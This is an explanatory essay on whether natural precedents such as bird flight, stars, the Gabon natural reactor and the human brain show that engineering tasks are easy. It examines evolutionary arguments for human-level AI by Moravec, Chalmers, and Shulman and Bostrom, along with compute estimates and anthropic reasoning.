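# Comparing the difficulty of engineering tasks that natural systems have and have not achieved

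## What is being compared and what "difficult" means

Historically, whether nature already does a job has been a poor guide to whether engineers can build a machine to do it, or how soon. People making such forecasts still often look for a natural example. Early aircraft designers looked to birds, fusion researchers look to stars, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) look to the human brain. Where nature offers no example, a forecaster may conclude that the task is hard.

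Flying animals gave engineers many models for powered flight. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers*, a paper on what aircraft designers can learn from animals, reports that powered flight evolved separately at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. The Wright brothers drew on such models, and on 17 December 1903 Orville Wright made what NASA describes as the first powered, controlled flight, covering 120 feet in 12 seconds.

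Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, powers the Sun and other stars but does not yet supply commercial power on Earth. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a July survey by the European Union's fusion organisation, found no device that combines high fusion performance with the duration and repeatability a power plant needs. Company schedules have slipped since then. According to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (23 November 2026), Helion Energy had until recently aimed to produce electricity at its first 50-megawatt station by 2028, and now aims for full power by the end of 2030.

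The wheel is an ancient invention with almost no natural model. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) favours the theory that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains invented it, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. The oldest surviving transport wheel, from Slovenia, is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old. No known animal moves on wheels. The nearest thing in biology is the flagellum of many bacteria, a corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor at its base, which is far too small for Copper Age miners to have seen.

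Three hand-picked cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they do show that "nature does it" and "it is easy" are separate claims. Both need to be worded more precisely before anyone can test how they are related.

### Natural precedents

A natural precedent is a case in which a natural system, living or not, already does what engineers want to do. Every natural precedent is an existence proof, an instance showing that something is physically possible. Some existence proofs are artificial. The Wrights' aircraft, for example, was an existence proof for every later aircraft builder.

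Some precedents are evolved systems, meaning organisms or parts of organisms that natural selection has shaped, such as a bird's wing or a human brain. Others are physical systems that were never alive, such as stars. A star shines because enough hydrogen collected in one place, and no process of trial and selection improved it. Some tasks, such as sending messages by radio, have no known natural precedent.

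The word "known" matters because a natural precedent may be discovered only after people have achieved the same thing themselves, as happened with nuclear fission. Fission is the splitting of heavy nuclei, and in a reactor each split triggers further ones. *Meet Oklo, the Earth's two-billion-year-old only known natural nuclear reactor* (Gil, 2018) describes a uranium deposit in Gabon where such a reaction ran by itself over two billion years ago, when natural uranium still held enough uranium-235, the form that splits readily. The first clue came in 1972, when, according to The Science Explorer, routine samples from the mine were found to contain only 0.600 percent uranium-235, less than ordinary ore. Enrico Fermi's team had started the first human-built reactor, Chicago Pile-1, thirty years earlier, on 2 December 1942. A forecaster in 1940 would have listed fission under "no precedent",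 and anyone who took that as a sign of difficulty would have been proved wrong two years later.

### Four senses of "difficult"

In the strongest sense, a task is difficult if it is physically impossible. Inventors have designed many perpetual-motion machines, but none can work. Fusion power is possible but still difficult. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, but engineers struggle to generate power from it, partly because a laboratory can't use gravity to hold the fuel together as a star does.

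A possible task may still be hard to find a design for. Search difficulty is the number of designs that a searcher using a given method must try before one works. The definition includes the method because someone who can calculate stresses beforehand will need fewer trials than someone who cannot. The wheel seems to have been easy to make, but its late appearance may not mean that its design was hard to find. A basic pair of wheels joined by a solid axle is a shaped log, and experimental archaeologists have produced usable rollers with axe-based methods, yet people had axes and logs for thousands of years before anyone made a cart. Perhaps most people had no use for the design. Alacoque and colleagues point out that wheels fixed to their axle turn corners badly, and that a mine, with its straight and level passages, was one of the few places where they would have been useful.

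For other tasks, the design is known but hard to make. Every living cell contains ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, and biologists know their parts. In July 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that feeds, grows, copies its genome and divides, but whose genome has no instructions for ribosomes. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that the researchers take ribosomes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and deliver them to the cell in tiny droplets. After about five rounds of division, the ribosomes have deteriorated and the cells falter. Only about 30 percent of the cells have inherited a complete genome by then, which may also contribute. One team member called making ribosomes from genetic instructions "a whole field in and of itself". It requires producing dozens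 of proteins and RNA strands and getting them to assemble in the right order.

Large machines can have the same problem. ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot fuel with magnets. US ITER's *ITER and the Fusion Ecosystem* (2026) calls it a "well-understood tokamak design", but the project's head, Barabaschi (2025), still lists repairs to vacuum vessel joints and cooling pipes among the project's achievements. ITER is a less clear example than the ribosome, because its builders also expect to learn physics from it.

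Lastly, a technology may be slow to arrive given the effort put into it. Elapsed time alone is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. The wheel came late in human history, but as far as anyone can tell, no one was putting much effort into inventing it. Fission took four years to go from its discovery in December 1938 to a working reactor, with the support of a wartime programme. Fusion has had decades and a great deal of money. Fusion for Energy identified about €20.35 billion of public funding and private capital in China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States for 2022 to 2025 alone. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, puts the industry's fundraising since 2021 at $14.2 billion, a total that overlaps with the previous one, and describes the technology as still unproven at commercial scale. The European Parliamentary Research Service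 (2026) expects ITER to be ready for its full fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, by 2039, at a construction cost of €18 billion to €22 billion.

A natural precedent of any kind shows that a task is possible, at least under the conditions in which the natural system works. An evolved precedent also shows that a search without a designer found a solution at least once, and that living tissue can grow it at ordinary temperatures. A nonliving precedent, such as a star, shows neither of these things. People disagree about how much this extra information helps an engineer.

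### Eight tasks side by side

The table gives the state of things in December 2026. Human-level AI here means a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Task | Done by organisms | Done by non-living nature | Done by engineers, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Yes: insects, pterosaurs, birds, bats | No; wind only carries things | 1903 |
| Fusion power | No | Yes: stars | Bombs from 1952; laboratory "ignition" in 2022; no commercial electricity yet |
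| Fission chain reaction | No | Yes: Gabon, about two billion years ago | 1942 |
| Wheeled transport | No animal; many bacteria have a rotary propeller | No; stones and logs roll whole, without an axle | Between about 3900 and 3500 BC |
| Radio communication | None known | Stars and lightning emit radio waves, without a message | Laboratory waves in the late 1880s; wireless telegraphy in the 1890s |
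| Solar energy capture | Yes: photosynthesis | Only as heat, wind and rain | First practical silicon solar cell, 1954 |
| Self-reproducing cell | Yes: all cellular life | Only at the origin of life | Not yet; SpudCell (2026) manages about five rounds with supplied ribosomes |
| Human-level AI | Human brains have the abilities | No | Not yet across nearly all tasks; ahead of experts in some |

Several of these entries would change if the task were worded differently. If the task were "rotary propulsion" instead of "wheeled transport", bacteria would be a precedent. If it were flight with the control of a hawkmoth, 1903 would no longer be the date engineers achieved it. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* describes the hawkmoth's muscles as timed to within a thousandth of a second during complex manoeuvres. Fusion "ignition" also has a narrow meaning. The Congressional Research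 Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* defines it as releasing more fusion energy than was directly used to create the reaction. This excludes the electricity needed to run the lasers, which a power station would have to cover.

The cell is the most contested row in the table. University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* quotes Kate Adamala, who leads the work, as saying that the team had replicated in chemistry "the complete set of behaviors of a cell". Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) uses the more guarded phrase "to life, or something close to it". Michael Jewett, a Stanford bioengineer outside the project, told Youmshajekian that researchers remain "pretty far away from something that's fully self-replicating". These descriptions differ because they apply different standards. SpudCell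 goes through the stages of a life cycle but doesn't make its own ribosomes, as a bacterium does. The table uses the bacterium as its standard.

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, a project outline from a group that studies the future of AI, gives a longer list of about thirty design problems, from flying and jumping to pumping blood and extracting energy from sunlight. For each, the group wanted to know how long engineers take to match the best evolved performance, and then to double or triple it, and how closely their first equally good design resembles the evolved one. Nearly everything on the list is something that organisms already do. Fusion, fission, radio and the wheel are missing. Any pattern in such data would show how engineers do on problems evolution has already solved, but would leave open whether tasks without an evolved precedent are harder.

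### Orders of magnitude

A "yes" in the table also does not show differences of scale, which writers on this subject usually express in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. For the fission row, Scientific American's *Nature's Nuclear Reactors* puts the average output of the Gabon reactors at about 100 kilowatts and that of a commercial nuclear plant at about 1,000 megawatts. The commercial plant is therefore about 10,000 times as powerful, a difference of four orders of magnitude.

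Orders of magnitude also suit search difficulty, because estimates of it are often so rough that a factor of two hardly matters. If an inventor can test one design a day, a search of a thousand trials takes under three years, while a search of a million, three orders of magnitude more, takes over 2,700. For the longer search, the inventor will need a faster way to test designs or a better idea of where to look.

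### Natural selection as a search

Evolved precedents come out of a search of an unusual kind. The members of a species vary, and offspring inherit much of that variation from their parents, while copying errors in DNA keep adding more. In a given environment some variants leave more offspring than others, so their traits become commoner in the next generation. Over many generations this amounts to a search through possible bodies in which each individual is one trial. It has no foresight: selection cannot favour a half-formed wing for the sake of the flight that it may one day allow. Every intermediate form must survive and reproduce well enough to carry the line on. (Slightly harmful changes do sometimes spread by chance, but a long run of them is unlikely.)

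Laboratory experiments show how much evolution can do without a plan. When biologists cut a bacterium's genome down to a near-minimal set of genes, its fitness fell by more than half, and 2,000 generations of evolution made up the loss. Bats illustrate the constraint on intermediate forms. *Palaeoatmosphere facilitates a gliding transition to powered flight in the Eocene bat* supports the hypothesis, which goes back to Darwin, that bat flight began with gliding and passed through intermediate forms whose function changed on the way. A membrane of skin benefits a gliding animal even if the animal cannot flap it.

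Human invention can proceed by small steps as well, and Alacoque and colleagues reconstruct the wheel in this manner. They start from loose logs under a load. Sockets on the underside of the cart then hold the rollers in place, which brings back some sliding friction but spares the miners from carrying spent rollers round to the front in a narrow tunnel. After that the middle of the roller gets thinner until it is an axle. For a cart of mass m, not counting the wheels, they derive the pushing force

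P = m g μ r / √(1 + μ²(1 − r²)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ the coefficient of friction between axle and cart, and r the axle's radius divided by the wheel's. With μ at 0.3, a plain roller (r = 1) needs a push equal to 30 percent of the cart's weight. An axle half as wide as the wheel brings that down to about 14.5 percent, and one a tenth as wide to about 2.9 percent. Each bit of thinning helps, so a search that only ever accepts improvements can get all the way there, and their design program did. They picked its starting shape and conditions by working backwards from the known answer, however, and there is no direct evidence of rollers in the region. The result makes a gradual route plausible without showing that the miners took it.

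Engineers do not have to follow such a route. They can borrow a part from an unrelated machine, or spend years on a device that does nothing useful until it is finished. They can also keep a design after losing the machine, as the Wrights did when their aircraft was damaged beyond repair after its fourth flight on 17 December 1903. A line of animals that all died on their first day in the air would have left no descendants in which flight could improve.

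## From "evolution did it" to "engineers can do it"

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so several writers have concluded that engineers should be able to produce intelligence too, perhaps quite soon. The same reasoning would apply to anything that evolution has produced, but its proponents have developed it most fully for AI.

### Birds, bats, insects and octopuses

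Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University, made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He pointed out that intelligent animals appear on two major branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs, whose common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerves. One of his examples is a filmed octopus that, after much probing, pulls the cork from a sunken fishbowl and eats the lobster inside. Such cases, he wrote, should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared building intelligent machines to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In his view, AI researchers lacked computing power, much as early aircraft builders had lacked engine power for the weight they had to lift. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million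 times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Moravec revised the argument in 1978 for *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He replaced "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological accomplishments, and he strengthened the principle. He argued that nobody should expect to find a device in the living world if it is too difficult for human technology to build, and that if people do find an evolved device, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task".

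The claim that engineers can do what evolution has done is false if it refers to the technology of a particular year. Every bacterium makes its own ribosomes, but no laboratory in 2026 has built a cell that does. The claim may well be true if it refers to what technology will ever achieve, but then it gives no date. Moravec did suggest one. He thought more powerful machines might provide the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", but machines had not reached it by the end of the 1980s.

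His reasons for optimism do not depend on that date. He argued that human culture also works by trying many possibilities and keeping the best, but people can predict the outcome of simple situations and exchange ideas on a massive scale. Designers can also work in stages. The number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of parts, so it is faster to perfect small subassemblies and then join them. Suppose a device has 30 parts and each part comes in two versions. Testing every combination takes 2³⁰ trials, about a billion. Testing three subassemblies of ten parts each takes 3 × 2¹⁰, about 3,000, plus a few more to fit them together. This works only if a designer can judge each subassembly separately, and the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution also benefited from working in stages, since cells came before organs and organs before large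 animals, so foresight and the exchange of ideas are better grounds for expecting engineers to be faster.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is an early objection to Moravec's emphasis on computing power. It expresses doubt that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also expresses the belief that the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. If so, what was missing was the right program, and the example of the octopus gives little help in writing it.

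### Two premises and an upper bound

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. He also set aside futures in which a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the work. His forecast is much more cautious than Moravec's and much easier to defend.

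Chalmers supported the conditional premise with the point about foresight. Evolution produced intelligence without using any, so people should in principle be able to produce it much faster by using theirs. He also listed possible objections, namely that evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, needed enormous luck, or followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. To deal with these, he reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously". Anyone who believes in supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then deny that evolution produced intelligence in this way, which is a harder position to hold.

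The rewording is a weaker answer to the objection from complexity. A history can be entirely mechanical and still be too long and intricate to repeat. Arkady Plotnitsky raised this point in a commentary on the paper, and Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that artificial evolution need not copy the original history. It only has to produce an intelligent system, and it may do so by a quite different route. He had no knockdown argument that the necessary complexity would come within reach in a few centuries, though he would be surprised if it did not. He gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail. Brain simulation also uses a natural precedent, but it copies the finished product, so engineers don't have to repeat or outdo the search that led to it.

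On internet forums, the argument often takes the form of an upper bound on difficulty, sometimes a "strict" one. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, gives a typical version. It argues that evolution, through repeated mutation, fit general-purpose reasoning into a box of about 1,000 cubic centimetres that runs on 10 watts. The difficulty of devising the necessary algorithms is therefore "upper bounded by evolution", and they can't be too complicated "in an absolute sense". The post leaves open whether running them on computer chips would take a lot of computing.

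Two commenters addressed the weak point in the post's argument. One objected that evolution works completely differently from a thinking designer and had a vast amount of physical "compute" to draw on. Another wrote that evolution's success doesn't show that the discovery was easy, "Just that it's possible". The poster replied that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on one planet is not so vast, and guessed that repeating it might take a planet-sized or even solar-system-sized supercomputer running for a few years. That guess gives a bound, but a computer that size is beyond any realistic engineering budget. The poster offered better evidence by pointing out that people have designed engines and computer processors, which evolution never produced in billions of years. These examples show that human design can be far more efficient than evolution on some problems, and they don't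 rely on the fact that evolution produced brains.

### From "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers"

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took the reasoning apart more carefully than anyone before them. What they call the argument from problem difficulty has four premises and a conclusion, here slightly reworded:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
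2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

"Non-hard" here describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gets there. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show which world we live in, because any beings who ask the question live on a planet where it succeeded.

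Shulman and Bostrom grant that engineers will soon do whatever is not extremely difficult for them. This also assumes that people are trying, which is a safe assumption for AI, though apparently few people were trying to invent the wheel.

The step from evolution to engineers is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about human problem-solving needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, because otherwise the argument would assume its conclusion. But someone who believes that engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution doesn't need the precedent, because they would expect engineers to succeed whether or not evolution had. The precedent matters only to people who think engineers can solve problems that were manageable for evolution but are less sure about the rest.

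The step can fail because a problem that is easy for one search method may be hard for another. Evolution tests enormous numbers of whole organisms in the real world, without anyone having to fund the tests. That should work comparatively well where hundreds of parts interact in ways nobody can predict, as they do in a living cell. Engineers do better where they can calculate in advance, or where a half-finished device is useless. If human intelligence depends on a great many unpredictable interactions, it may have been manageable for evolution and may still be hard for engineers.

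One kind of outside evidence is engineers' record on other problems that evolution has solved. They have achieved powered flight and solar energy capture, but not a cell that reproduces without supplied parts. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, though someone could estimate one by completing AI Impacts' study of a longer list. Progress in AI itself is more direct evidence, but the closer researchers come to building such a system, the less anyone needs the precedent of evolution to argue that they can.

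### Replaying evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom's second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, makes no general claim about human ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a test called a fitness function, and copies the best with random changes. The argument retains the premises that evolution produced intelligence and that this was non-hard, and adds that computers will before long be fast enough to carry out as much selection as evolution did, within a human timescale. If so, engineers could produce intelligence by repeating selection enough times, without understanding how intelligence works.

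Whether engineers could realistically repeat evolution depends on how much computing it would take. They could skip much of the process, because their machines run on electricity and they need not reinvent the chemistry of the cell. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Evaluating the fitness function usually takes most of the computing in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain plausibly means simulating it, so they counted neurons instead of animals.

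Insects dominate the total. The world has about 10¹⁹ of them, and giving each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. Another factor of ten covers everything else, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10²⁵. (Before agriculture, all human brains together held fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.) Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude to that, and models that treat groups of neurons as units take two or three off the simple figure. The cost per neuron thus runs from about 1 to about 10¹⁰ operations per second. Replaying a billion years in one year means running everything 10⁹ times faster than life. The required speed is

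10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ speed-up × (1 to 10¹⁰) operations per neuron per second = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end appears to be three orders of magnitude too small. A corrected figure would better fit their conclusion that a century would not close the gap. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude, just reaching the printed lower end of 10³¹.

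Computers have since grown faster at roughly the expected rate. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the leader in November 2026 runs at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. These are double-precision operations, the kind used in scientific simulations, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). AI data centres use lower-precision arithmetic and perform more operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists a Meta site as the largest in operation in late May 2026, with capacity equivalent to 760,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the site could reach 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second.

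| Computer | Operations per second | Short of 10³⁴ by | Short of 10⁴⁴ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, top machine cited in 2012 | 10¹⁶ | 18 orders | 28 orders |
| LineShine, top machine in November 2026 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 16 orders | 26 orders |
| Largest AI data centre in May 2026, 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 13 orders | 23 orders |

The total computation is just as far out of reach. A year at the lower speed comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the first AI model to use more than 10²⁶ operations, about 15 orders of magnitude fewer, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. xAI trained it on data and did not try to replay evolution.

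A straightforward replay of evolution is therefore hopeless for now, but no sensible engineer would attempt one. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and slow down growth, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Lineages got stuck on designs that no small change could improve, where a person would have noticed and started again with a different design. An engineer could avoid most of this waste, and could also score a candidate on a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

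Shulman and Bostrom write that this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". A better estimate would require knowing what share of past selection went into the parts of intelligence that engineers cannot get with less computation, and how smoothly small changes to a program lead towards intelligence. Nobody has measured either. Some choices could even increase the computation needed. A sceptic may insist that general intelligence will evolve only in a realistic world, which a computer would have to simulate but evolution did not. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment built to reward reasoning would probably work better, but they give no estimate.

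If neurons take the least computation to simulate and the saving is largest, the replay needs 10⁹ operations per second, which an ordinary phone exceeds. If they take the most and the saving is smallest, it needs 10³⁹. A range of 30 orders of magnitude gives no reason to expect success soon, and none to rule it out. Shulman and Bostrom therefore fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which relies on the unsupported inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do.

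### What evolution's success puts a limit on

Since human brains exist, human-level intelligence is possible, and the least mass and power it requires can be no greater than a brain's. At 10 watts, a brain uses about 1,750 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which covers a good deal of learning as well as thinking. These upper bounds apply to the best design in any material, however, and engineers may never find that design or may be unable to make it. A machine built from computer chips could need far more. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, over four million times as much as a brain.

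The amount of search needed also has an upper bound, as long as the searcher uses evolution's method and life on Earth was not exceptionally lucky. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each creature counts as one trial, evolution produced human intelligence, along with everything else that evolved, in at most 10⁴⁰ trials.

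Evolution's success puts no useful bound on the years of human work a task would take. Engineers testing a million designs every second for a million years would cover about 3 × 10¹⁹, more than ten orders of magnitude short of Baum's lower figure, so they could not realistically succeed by searching as evolution did. They could in principle set up a planet and wait for evolution to repeat itself, which gives an upper bound of a few billion years, but that is too loose to help a forecaster. A tighter bound requires a claim about how much better than evolution people are at searching.

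The size of evolution's search is no evidence that engineers will be slow. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic about flying machines objects that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The sceptic was right about birds, but people flew in 1903 after a tiny fraction as many trials.

### An illustrative calculation

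A precedent can still raise the odds of success without showing when it will happen. The numbers in this example are invented to show how. Suppose a task takes 10ᴰ trials of search, and a forecaster considers every value of D from 0 to 60 equally likely. If people can manage up to 10²⁰ trials, roughly the size of the million-year programme above, the chance that the task is within their reach is 20/60, or one third.

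The forecaster now learns that evolution has done it. Evolution could not have made more than 10⁴⁰ trials, which rules out every value of D above 40. The values from 0 to 40 remain equally likely, and people can cover 20 of those 40 orders of magnitude, so the chance rises to 20/40, or one half. In general, if people can cover h orders of magnitude and the precedent rules out everything above b, the chance becomes h/b, as long as h is no larger than b.

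Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

| Assumption | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 50% |
| The precedent rules out only values above 55 | 33% | 36% |
| The precedent rules out all values above 25 | 33% | 80% |
| People can cover only 5 orders of magnitude | 8% | 12.5% |
| The forecaster first gave a one-in-four chance that the task was physically impossible | 25% | 50% |
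| There is an even chance that difficulty for evolution is unrelated to difficulty for people | 33% | 42% |

A forecaster learns more from the precedent if they had doubted that the task was possible at all. The chance they assign to it doubles, whereas in the basic case it rises by half. Birds were therefore good evidence against the view that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, but weaker evidence against the view that it was a long way off.

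The last row quantifies the step that Shulman and Bostrom questioned. The basic calculation measures evolution's search and the engineers' search on the same scale, so anything within 10⁴⁰ trials for one is also within 10⁴⁰ trials for the other. If the two scales are unrelated, the precedent leaves the chance at one third. If the scales are equally likely to be identical or unrelated, the chance is halfway between one third and one half, about 42 percent. A forecaster who thinks foresight makes people much better searchers than evolution should raise the figure, but that means assuming people have a longer reach, which has to be justified by their record as engineers.

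The cut-off at 40 also assumes that the number of trials on Earth was enough to produce intelligence reliably. If Earth was the one lucky planet among a great many, the typical search is far longer than the one that happened here, and D could be above 40.

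## Whether nature's success was likely or lucky

People would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as in the hard case that Shulman and Bostrom describe. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only cases compatible with their own existence. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may therefore be no evidence that it evolves often.

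### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from the fact that they exist, and the strength of the precedent depends on the answer. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group of beings they count themselves among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which its supporters usually add to SSA, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

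Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. God creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up but not the result.

| Rule | Before seeing the room number | After finding that it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

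Under SSA, a low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails. Under SIA, tails is much more probable before you learn your room number, because it produces a hundred times as many people, and learning that your number is low cancels that advantage.

Suppose the rooms are instead 1,000 planets that have life, and that intelligence evolves on all of them if it is easy and on exactly one if it is hard. The two possibilities start out equally likely. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, they remain equally likely, since every intelligent being in either universe comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the easy case becomes 1,000 times as likely as the hard one. Someone who ignored the bias and treated Earth as a planet picked at random would get the same answer.

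SIA preserves the evolutionary precedent, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in the hard case, SIA favours the easy case by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if that evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. Under SIA, anyone who suspects even slightly that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should also be certain that it does. However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually appeared soon after a planet formed, few civilisations would find, as humans do, that theirs took 4.5 billion years.

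The trouble with SSA is that its answers can change with the reference class, and nobody has an agreed way to choose one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method intended to avoid both problems. It uses the probability that a person with exactly these memories exists, multiplied by the probability of being that person out of all the observers there are. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales and has never learned how many people live there or in the United States. More Welsh people means more chances for someone exactly like Alice to exist, but more people in total means a smaller chance of being her. Together these make her evidence proportional to

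Welsh population / (Welsh population + US population).

If Alice first thought every Welsh share of the population equally likely, the chance that Wales is the larger country rises from one half to three quarters. Unlike someone who accepts SIA, she gets no reason to think the total population is large. Brewer and colleagues argue that once the reference class is big enough for the question, enlarging it makes no real difference, though they leave the formal theory to later work.

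### Which precedents the bias affects

Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a trait whose presence on Earth is, under SSA, ordinary evidence of how commonly it evolves, because intelligent beings could exist on a planet without it. If echolocation is equally likely at first to occur on 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the 100 percent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the other.

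Flight is a similar case. Humans have no flying ancestors, so people could presumably exist on a planet where nothing flew, although flying insects do pollinate many food plants. Flight also evolved at least four separate times, which would be very unlikely if it were extremely hard to evolve. The four groups of flying animals shared some advantages, including muscles, nerves and a fairly dense atmosphere. Aircraft builders have the same atmosphere, so it hardly matters whether Earth was lucky to have it.

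Observers like us need a star, so we would see the Sun whether stars were common or rare. But astronomers can see other stars, and *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) puts the number in the observable universe at around 10²², so stars are common. This selection bias is a problem only where people cannot look at other cases, as with life, since nobody has yet found a second planet that has it.

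| Precedent | Do observers of our kind need it? | Independent cases known |
|---|---|---|
| Animal flight | No | At least four |
| Natural fission reactor | No | One site, in Gabon |
| Stars | Yes | About 10²² |
| Capture of light by living things | Yes, in the form that releases oxygen | At least two, but only one of the oxygen-releasing form |
| Self-reproducing cell | Yes | One |
| Human-level intelligence | Yes | One |

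The entry for light comes from *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), which reports that bacteria evolved two chemically different ways of using light. Intelligence and the cell are the precedents most exposed to the bias. They are also the two tasks in the report's list that organisms perform and engineers have not yet fully matched.

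### Octopuses, crows and apes

Any ability that intelligent observers need must have evolved at least once among their ancestors. Observer selection does not guarantee that it also evolved in other lineages, so convergent (repeated) evolution is evidence that the ability was likely to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, explain why a second origin is strong evidence against an extremely slow evolutionary step. If a step takes β years on average, the chance that it happens again within τ years is 1 − e^(−τ/β). A step that takes a trillion years on average has about a 0.1 percent chance of repeating within a billion years. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times by their count, so evolving it cannot be astronomically difficult.

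The octopus gives the best evidence on whether the evolution of complex brains was likely or lucky. Its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and may be as intelligent as apes.

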